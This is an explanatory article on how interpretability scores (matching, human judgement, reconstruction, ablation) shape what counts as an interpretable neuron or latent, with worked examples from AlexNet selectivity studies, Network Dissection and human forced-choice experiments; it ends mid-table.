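# How the choice of score shapes what counts as an interpretable feature

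## Units, features and four kinds of score

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore break the trained network into pieces and study what each piece responds to and what it does. There are too many pieces to discuss one at a time, so researchers score them. The scores measure different things, so a piece can do well on one and badly on another.

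### Neurons, channels and activations

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and usually passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and the neuron fires when its activation is above zero or a threshold that a researcher picks. Networks that process images often have channels, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. Each channel produces a grid of activations, which researchers usually reduce to one number by taking the largest or the average. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate set of activations for each one.

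A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' activations on one input. A layer of 512 neurons gives a vector of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space with 512 axes, one per neuron. Researchers can also measure along a line that slants across the axes, called a direction, by taking a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any single number of this kind that could have a meaning of its own, whether it comes from a neuron, a channel or a direction.

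A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, that researchers think the network represents. A single unit may or may not represent it. The term "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They used the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

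A neural network's activity is easy to record but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

Some neurons come close to standing for one feature, but others respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image-classification network, that respond to curves at a particular angle. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that these share by generating images that excite the neuron, but the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Language models have similar neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity*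 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

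The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two numbers. Suppose the three colour directions point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the reading for each colour is how far the stored vector extends along its direction. If the input contains only red, at strength 1, the red reading is 1, while the green and blue readings are both cos 120° = −0.5. Those two false readings are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, which makes all three readings correct. If red and green are both present at strength 1, the red and green readings are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. If all three colours are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and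 all three readings are 0.

So the scheme works when features rarely occur together, as is true of sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five artificial features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have much more room, because although a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition,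 while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

Olah and colleagues found something that looks like superposition in InceptionV1. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

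If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a rotation is enough to produce them. If two features in two dimensions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features although the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give a different example, a network with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for context A alone, the network can predict A's token with certainty but has to split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (the error that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for A and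 B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along slanted, overlapping directions, then inspecting neurons one by one will miss them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding the directions. It is a small second network, which researchers train on activation vectors recorded from the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector and computes an activation for each entry in a large dictionary, and nearly all of these come out as zero. Each entry is a latent. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few latents that are active. Bricken and colleagues write the result as

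x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent *i* on that input, and dᵢ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards a close copy and penalises activity among the latents.

In the colour example, an ideal SAE would have three latents, one along each colour's direction. Pure green sits at about (−0.5, 0.87), so both stored numbers are nonzero and neither means "green". The SAE would turn this pair into one active latent and two inactive ones. Real SAEs are much bigger. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.

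An SAE produces latents, each of which may or may not match a feature of the network. Many papers call the latents themselves "features", but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already refers to several different ideas. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe that nobody has the true labels for a language model's internal features. Without those labels to check latents against, researchers use quantities they can measure instead.

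### What a score is

A score is a rule that takes a unit, a set of inputs and sometimes an explanation in words, and returns a number. Oikarinen and colleagues show that a large family of scores needs only two lists and measures how well they agree. The first list holds the unit's activation on each input, and the second records whether the concept in the explanation is present in that input. The second list can come from a labelled dataset, human raters or a language model. The same unit and explanation can get a different score on a different set of inputs.

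The scores in the cases that follow are of four kinds.

| Kind of score | The question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Matching | How closely does the unit's activity follow the presence of a concept? |
| Human judgement | Can people tell from examples what the unit responds to? |
| Reconstruction | How much of the network's activity can a set of latents rebuild? |
| Ablation | What changes in the network's output when someone switches the unit off? |

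Correlation is a matching score. It compares the two lists without first sorting activations into "on" and "off", so it reflects how strongly a unit fires as well as whether it fires. Reconstruction, unlike the other scores, gives one number to a whole dictionary and doesn't involve an explanation. For ablation, researchers usually set a unit's activation to zero, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. A latent isn't part of the network, so they subtract its contribution from the activation vector and pass on the remainder. They can also increase a unit's activation to push the output in a chosen direction, which they call steering.

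Matching scores and human judgement scores overlap. In what Oikarinen and colleagues consider perhaps the most common test, researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether a description fits them. People make the judgements, but the result is a matching score because it measures the share of those inputs that contain the concept.

### Three claims inside the word "interpretable"

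Someone who calls a unit interpretable may mean that a person can describe when it fires. They may mean that the description is accurate over all inputs, including the ones nobody looked at when writing it. Or they may mean that the network uses the unit in the way described. One of these claims can be true of a unit when the others are false.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, illustrate the difference between accuracy and use with a clear explanation of a neuron, "years between 2000 and 2003". To test its accuracy, they would check whether the neuron fires on "2001" and "2002" and stays silent on "pizza" and "$5.75". Even if the explanation passes, the network might not use the neuron when it handles years. To find out, they would give the network a prompt such as "The year after 2002 is", replace the neuron's activation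 with its value for a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. In their terms, the accuracy test shows at most that the neuron encodes a concept, and only the intervention can show that the network uses it.

A unit's effect can also differ in content from what activates it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, illustrate this with a latent that fires on words about cats and, when amplified, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The label "cats" fits what activates the latent but is a poor description of its effect. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns from activations alone, so in theory its latents could reflect patterns in the training text that are irrelevant to how the network works. They want each latent in a good dictionary to have an interpretable account of when it is active, on varied data, and effects on later layers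 that fit that account.

A unit can also be important to how a network works even if no one can describe it. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to define features as things humans can understand. AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that chemists don't yet recognise.

Human judgement mainly tests whether a description is possible, while matching scores mainly test whether it is accurate. Ablation only partly tests how the model uses the unit. A drop in performance shows that the unit matters, but someone still has to check that the description predicts what got worse. Reconstruction doesn't test any of these claims for an individual unit.

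### Precision and recall

Two matching scores come up often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs contain a dog, and a unit fires on 20 of the 1,000, 15 of which contain a dog. The proposed explanation for the unit is "dogs".

Recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that contain the concept, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. A person who looks only at the 20 photographs that activate the unit will think "dogs" is a decent description, because they will never see the 35 photographs of dogs that did not. Measuring recall also requires labelling only 20 photographs instead of 1,000. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as a main reason why studies with paid human raters have measured only recall.

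These definitions treat the explanation as a prediction of the unit's behaviour. If the explanation is "dogs", the unit should fire on 50 photographs, and it fires on 15 of them. Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both define precision and recall this way. One can equally treat the unit as a dog detector and ask how often it is right, which swaps the two terms. Some vision papers do this, including an influential 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues, so what they call precision is called recall here. Bricken and colleagues use a different pair of terms.

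| Quantity | Explanation as prediction (used here) | Unit as detector | *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of the inputs on which the unit fires, the share that contain the concept | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
| Of the inputs that contain the concept, the share on which the unit fires | Precision | Recall | Sensitivity |

### Firing frequency and magnitude

Two properties of a unit affect its scores regardless of what the unit means. The first is firing frequency, the share of inputs on which the unit is active. The dog unit is active on 20 of 1,000 inputs, or 2%, but units can fire far less often. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data that Bricken and colleagues used, so a latent that fired on all Arabic script and nothing else would be active on about one token in 770. A random sample of a few hundred tokens could easily include none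 that activate it.

Magnitude is how strongly a unit is active when it fires. An average over all inputs combines magnitude with frequency. A unit that fires on 1% of inputs with an activation of 10 has the same overall average, 0.1, as a unit that fires on 10% of inputs with an activation of 1. Ablating the first unit changes fewer activation vectors but removes more from each.

For some units, the firing frequency depends partly on how the researcher defines firing. Most latents are exactly zero on most inputs, so it is clear when they fire. But a neuron may be slightly active nearly all the time, so researchers often count only its strongest activations, say the top 5%, as firing. Every neuron then has a firing frequency of 5%, regardless of how often it was active.

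## One AlexNet neuron under several measures of selectivity

AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels and is followed by two layers of 4,096 neurons each, fc6 and fc7, and then the output. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs ...?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) computed different measures of selectivity for the same units in these layers. A unit is selective if it responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. The researchers ran about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through the network and scored 5,210 units on the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly.

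The AlexNet unit fc6.1199 responds strongly to Monarch butterflies. It scores 0.98 and 0.92 out of 1 on two published measures of selectivity. But 72 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs don't activate it, and nearly all the photographs that activate it show something else. Gale and colleagues concluded that networks like AlexNet have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

### The 60 strongest images

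The score of 0.98 is based on a procedure that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, cut each one down to the region responsible, and showed the set to crowd workers. The workers named a common theme, anything from "vertical lines" to "kitchen", and marked the images that didn't fit it. A unit with 50 lamps among its 60 images scored 50/60, or 0.83. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 0.75, the cut-off for a detector.

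Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's own labels instead of crowd workers. Their measure, the top-60 class share, is the fraction of the 60 images that belong to the most common class. For fc6.1199, 59 of the 60 are Monarchs. This test is stricter in one respect, because ImageNet divides butterflies among several classes. A unit that responded equally to all butterflies would get a low class share, even though a crowd worker would have written "butterfly" for its images.

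The measure uses only the top 60 photographs. The unit would still have scored 0.98 if the other 1,182 Monarchs had left it silent. Their activations span the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95, and average about 39. Gale and colleagues point out that the 59 Monarchs in the top 60 are only 5% of all Monarchs. That figure is weak evidence against the unit, because even a perfect detector's top 60 would contain only 4.8% of the 1,241 Monarchs. The 72 photographs that left the unit silent are stronger evidence against it.

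A unit may also miss many examples of an object because other units respond to them. In the network that Zhou and colleagues trained to recognise scenes, 15 units in one layer responded to buildings and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded to a particular kind of lamp. The top-60 class share can't distinguish a unit for one kind of lamp from a unit for all lamps.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

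Informedness covers the whole range of activations by counting the photographs that activate a unit above a threshold. It is the hit rate, which is the share of Monarchs above the threshold, minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of all other photographs above it. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often on both groups. Gale and colleagues tried every class and every threshold for each unit and kept the highest score. That score was 0.82 for fc6.1199, and the highest in the network was 0.91, for another Monarch unit.

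These scores are high, but the paper also reports that more than 99% of the images above the best threshold for fc6.1199 are false alarms. Both results can hold because Monarchs are rare in the test set, at about one photograph in 580. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of the Monarchs and 10% of everything else, for an informedness of 0.80. It fires on about 1,117 of the 1,241 Monarchs and 72,030 of the 720,295 other photographs, so only 1.5% of the images that activate it are Monarchs. If the test set had only 1,241 other photographs, the same unit would produce 124 false alarms, and 90% of the images that activate it would be Monarchs.

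The paper's wording is confusing on this point. Its methods section defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-Monarchs above the threshold, and with an informedness of 0.82 that share can't exceed 18%. The figure of 99% is the share of above-threshold images that aren't Monarchs. (Worked out from the published counts, it is at most about 98.7%.)

A stricter measure is recall at perfect precision (both terms in the detector sense), the share of a class that activates the unit more strongly than any image from any other class. The highest value in AlexNet was 0.08, for the neuron fc7.255, which has a top-60 class share of 0.97. At least one photograph from another class therefore activated fc7.255 more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did. A single photograph out of 720,295 can determine this score, so one wrong label could make it far too low. For this reason, Gale and colleagues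 also computed a version that tolerates 5% false alarms, and found a similar pattern.

This standard may be too strict for a hidden unit, because AlexNet doesn't identify a Monarch from fc6.1199 alone. The next layer combines 4,096 neurons. For the earlier unit with 90% hits and 10% false positives, the odds of a Monarch are 1 to 580 before it fires. Its firing multiplies the odds by nine, but the probability is still only 1.5%. If three such units fire and their errors are independent, the odds are 729 to 580, or a probability of 56%. With four units, the probability is 92%. Real neurons make correlated errors, so the gain would be smaller, but a network can build a reliable classifier from units that would each fail as detectors.

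The standard is a fair test of the label "Monarch detector", because someone who reads that label will expect a Monarch when the unit fires and will usually be wrong. But the unit clearly carries information about Monarchs, and the standard is a poor test of that. Gale and colleagues partly agree. They call the level of selectivity that a detector needs a terminological question, and suggest that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarch photographs than in others. They also offer a more lenient definition, which requires a unit to have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The second condition still depends on the base rate, so the unit in the example would pass on the balanced test set and fail on ImageNet.

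### Why average activation favours sparse units

The score of 0.92 is the unit's class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted it from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. It compares the unit's average activation on its favourite class, μ₁, with its average on all the other classes, μ₂:

CCMAS = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

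A score of 0 means that the averages are equal, and a score of 1 means that only one class activates the unit.

Unit fc6.1199 has an average activation of 39.2 on Monarchs, so a CCMAS of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 on all other images. The second average is low mainly because the unit does not activate on 596,734 photographs, or 83% of the total. Among the images that do activate it, the averages are roughly 42 for Monarchs and 9.5 for the rest, which would give a CCMAS of about 0.63.

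The reason is easiest to see in a unit that always fires at the same strength. If it fires on a share *p* of its favourite class and a share *q* of the other images, CCMAS is (p − q)/(p + q) and informedness is p − q. CCMAS is therefore informedness divided by p + q, which shrinks as the unit fires less often. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, both scores are 0.8. If the unit fires a hundred times less often on both groups, CCMAS is still 0.8, but informedness drops to 0.008.

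The table compares three made-up units with fc6.1199. The third assumes 1,000 classes of equal size, with 720 images each.

| Unit | CCMAS | Best informedness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fires at 10 on 5% of one class and is silent on everything else | 1 | 0.05 |
| Fires at 10 on all of one class and at 5 on everything else | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fires equally strongly on 20 images from 20 different classes | 0.96 | 0.001 |
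| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The second unit separates its class perfectly, since any threshold between 5 and 10 works, but its constant background activity keeps its CCMAS low. The third unit has no class preference. It scores 0.96 because CCMAS takes the best of 1,000 classes, and one image in a class of 720 is a much higher rate than 19 among the other 719,280.

Real units show the same problem. About two thirds of the fc7 neurons that Gale and colleagues scored have a CCMAS above 0.9. Neuron fc6.582 has a CCMAS of 0.93, but only one of the 100 images that activate it most comes from the class that gives it that score. Another neuron, fc7.0, scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans make up the largest share of its top images. Across the units in AlexNet, CCMAS has a correlation of only 0.38 with top-image class share and 0.14 with informedness.

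One remedy is to work out how selective a unit would look by chance. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) does this for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It derives the distribution of its selectivity measures for a unit with no real preference, and counts a unit as selective only if it scores significantly above that distribution. Some neurons pass this test and are moderately selective. *Feature contamination* (2024) instead uses a close variant of the simpler index to compare neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

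### Overlap with labelled pixels

The top-60 class share and CCMAS, as Gale and colleagues used them, can only detect concepts that are ImageNet classes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a much wider list of about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials and parts of objects. Most of these concepts are labelled pixel by pixel in their images. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They then enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of pixels in both the marked region and the concept, divided by the number in either. A channel counts as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04. The method needs a grid of activations, so it can't score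 fc6.1199.

The cut-off is low. Suppose a concept covers 0.5% of all pixels, the same area as the channel's marked region. The channel then passes if just 7.7% of the marked pixels fall on the concept, because 7.7/(100 + 100 − 7.7) = 0.04. But if a concept covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, no channel can pass, because the IoU stays below 0.04 even when every marked pixel is on the concept. The actual figures shift somewhat because the method leaves out images that have no labels of the relevant kind. Bau and colleagues defend the choice by noting that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but keep networks in the same order. That supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that a particular channel with an IoU of 0.05 detects the concept it is labelled with.

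In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe a channel in a scene-recognition network that Network Dissection labels "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. They searched for combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT, and found that the channel responds to sports grounds in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields. This longer description has an IoU of 0.17. Across the whole layer, allowing up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. They also inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic.

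Gale and colleagues tested channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from classes of bus. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the channel with the highest IoU for buses, 0.11, had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most. Another channel, with an IoU of 0.08, had 58, the most of any channel they tested. A channel would have 0.3 buses in its top 100 by chance, so 58 is a very strong preference. Even the channel with none was, on average, about three times as active on buses as on other images. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one label, so a response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled as a traffic light would count as a false alarm.

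People mostly agreed with the labels in the last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues took the 194 of 256 channels for which raters had confirmed an earlier human description, and asked whether the automatic label also described the images. It did for 71%, compared with 91% for the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the list had too few suitable colours and textures.

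IoU can also change a lot while the network's accuracy stays the same. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of a layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. These directions hold the same information, since the next layer could undo the change and give identical answers. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so concepts line up with individual channels far more often than with random directions.

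### Images made to excite a unit

Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge units from synthesised images. For each unit, they used an image generator to make images that activated it as strongly as possible while still looking realistic. Five or six volunteers looked at a panel of 100 of these images and said whether the images showed a common object, animal or place.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of those, human label matches the class of the most activating photograph | Of those, human label matches the CCMAS class |
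| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The output units score well, as expected, because training assigns each of them a class. In the hidden layers, few panels showed a recognisable object, and when people agreed on one, the other measures often indicated a different class. The pictures for one conv5 channel looked like dogs to everyone, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its highest CCMAS was for computer monitors. The conv5 percentages in the last two columns are based on only about 11 channels.

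The figures are low partly because volunteers had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. The crowd workers in the 2014 study could name any of these, and they put many units in those categories. A channel for orange and black stripes would therefore count as interpretable only in the 2014 study.

### Removing selective units

None of these measures shows whether a network uses its selective units. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting one unit at a time to zero and comparing the rise in loss on test images with the unit's CCMAS. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective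 units tended to be less important. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective units could be misleading.

The use of CCMAS may explain some of this result, because a unit that fires on very few images can have a high CCMAS, and removing it can't change many predictions. But Morcos and colleagues found much the same result when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. They noted that they had studied selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

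In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average over classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the channels in conv5, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

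Among 365 classes with 200 test images each, the worst-hit class will lose some accuracy by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the same layer, and found that this lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing channels did. They also removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt accuracy on a given class most. Removing five channels lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference.

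Selectivity predicts this narrower kind of importance reasonably well. Zhou and colleagues used the selectivity of channels in three trained networks to build a classifier that predicts which class's accuracy will fall most when a channel is removed. On two further networks it was right 38% of the time, against about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Concept scores from Network Dissection did about equally well. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of the effect on overall accuracy. The two papers therefore agree on the measurements but differ over whether to count the loss in overall accuracy or the loss for individual classes.

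*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) measured a unit's importance by the largest loss of accuracy in any one class, as Zhou and colleagues had done, and found that this measure's correlation with selectivity was only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off groups of neurons specific to angry and happy speech lowered a model's accuracy on those two emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. Switching off random neurons had no effect.

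These results support the modest claim that the network relies on units like the bed channel for some scenes that contain beds. They don't show that such a unit is a bed detector in the strict sense, because a unit can be useful for recognizing a class while missing many of its members and firing on much else. Gale and colleagues interpret the ablation results this way.

### Training networks to be less selective

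Ablating a single unit can make the information it carries seem unimportant, because removing the unit does little harm if other units carry the same information. This weakness affects both sides of this dispute. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add that ablation only tests a network that was trained with the unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place.

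They instead changed the training, using a loss function equal to the usual classification loss minus α times the average selectivity of the network's units, calculated in the same way as CCMAS. Training therefore rewards selectivity when α is positive and penalises it when α is negative. They left the output layer out of the average, since it has to be selective. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

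When trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the 18-layer network ResNet18 had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its normal level. Accuracy suffered only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a similar network could lose more than half its selectivity with no measurable loss of accuracy, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest α tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

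Leavitt and Morcos tested two other explanations. The network might have moved its selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units, which the penalty doesn't measure, but the penalty also reduced the selectivity of the most selective direction they found in each layer. When they rewarded selectivity instead, units might have raised their CCMAS scores by becoming inactive on nearly all images, but most were still active on at least 80% of images at a setting where accuracy had already dropped.

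The experiment shows that an image classifier can do well with little class selectivity. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units, since the penalty produces a network with a different solution. It also doesn't cover selectivity for features smaller than a class. A channel that responds to wheels is active on cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity is fairly low even without the penalty.

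In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a 50-layer network through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell in all but the last of the network's four blocks. Penalising selectivity from the start permanently reduced the network's accuracy, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first pass. In the finished network, removing the most selective channels did less harm than removing random ones in the first three blocks, and more harm in the last. Ranadive and colleagues regard the selective units in earlier layers as leftovers from a stage of training when the network needed them. The results also explain some of the disagreement between the ablation studies, because the effect of removing selective units depends on the layer.

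Most of this work used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same inputs through two separately trained models and identified "shared" neurons, pairs that were each other's closest match by correlation. The number of shared neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by more than half. The shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. An average over all neurons in a large model would therefore obscure a small, highly selective group.

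### Interpretable units and accurate models

Mu and Andreas used another method to test whether interpretable units help. For each neuron, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activate that neuron, and compared this with the IoU of the neuron's best explanation. In a network that recognises scenes, the correlation was 0.31, so the model tended to be right more often when neurons with better-fitting explanations fired. In a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation was −0.60.

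The sign changes because the two lists contain different kinds of concepts. The list for images contained objects, parts and colours that people had labelled in scenes, which help in recognising a scene. The list for sentences contained individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. Rules built from these are too simple for the task, so a neuron that closely fits one is probably following a shortcut in the training data. One such neuron fires when the second sentence contains a word like "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and pushes the model towards the answer "contradiction". A high IoU correctly shows that this neuron is easy to describe, but the behaviour described is a flaw in the model.

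Neither correlation comes from an ablation. The model might do badly on the inputs that activate a neuron simply because those inputs are hard. But Mu and Andreas did find some causal evidence. They could change the models' answers in predictable ways by inserting words or image patches chosen to activate particular neurons.

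## People judging what a unit responds to

A measure that depends on labels can only find concepts that somebody has labelled. People can notice other themes, so researchers also score a unit by showing people examples of what activates it. The scores then depend on which examples people see and what they are asked to do with them.

### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a forced-choice task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. A participant sees nine photographs that activate a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating set, without having to name what the unit responds to. The unit's score is the share of correct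 answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

The experiment covered 767 units in nine vision models. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit, so if a unit's true score is 0.8, the standard error of its measured score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.07. Scores for single units are therefore rough, but model averages are precise enough to compare.

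Participants scored about 0.8 on all nine models. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the right answer, and half of those guesses were correct, a score of 0.8 means that they recognised the answer in 60% of trials and guessed it in another 20%. They did worse when the reference images were synthesised to excite the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues had expected larger models to score higher, since a model with more units has less need for superposition. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved the scores. Most differences between models weren't statistically significant, and the newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, the oldest. A thirteenfold range of model sizes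 is narrow by current standards, but a newer experiment supports this result. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested six vision transformers with 377 participants, who predicted where in a new image a feature would fire or described what it represents. The ranking of the models was similar on both tasks. Large general-purpose models such as DINOv2 and CLIP were less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images.

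### Less extreme images

The standard version of the task uses a tiny part of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues built 20 trials per unit from its 200 strongest and 200 weakest images. At each end, 180 images served as references and 20 as test images. The 200 strongest are about 0.015% of the photographs in ImageNet's training set.

The experiment was repeated on two models, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. This time the test images came from further inside the range, while the reference images still came from the extremes.

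| Version | Source of the strongly activating test image | Images that activate the unit more strongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | The 200 strongest | Fewer than 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | About 13,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | About 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | About 190,000 |

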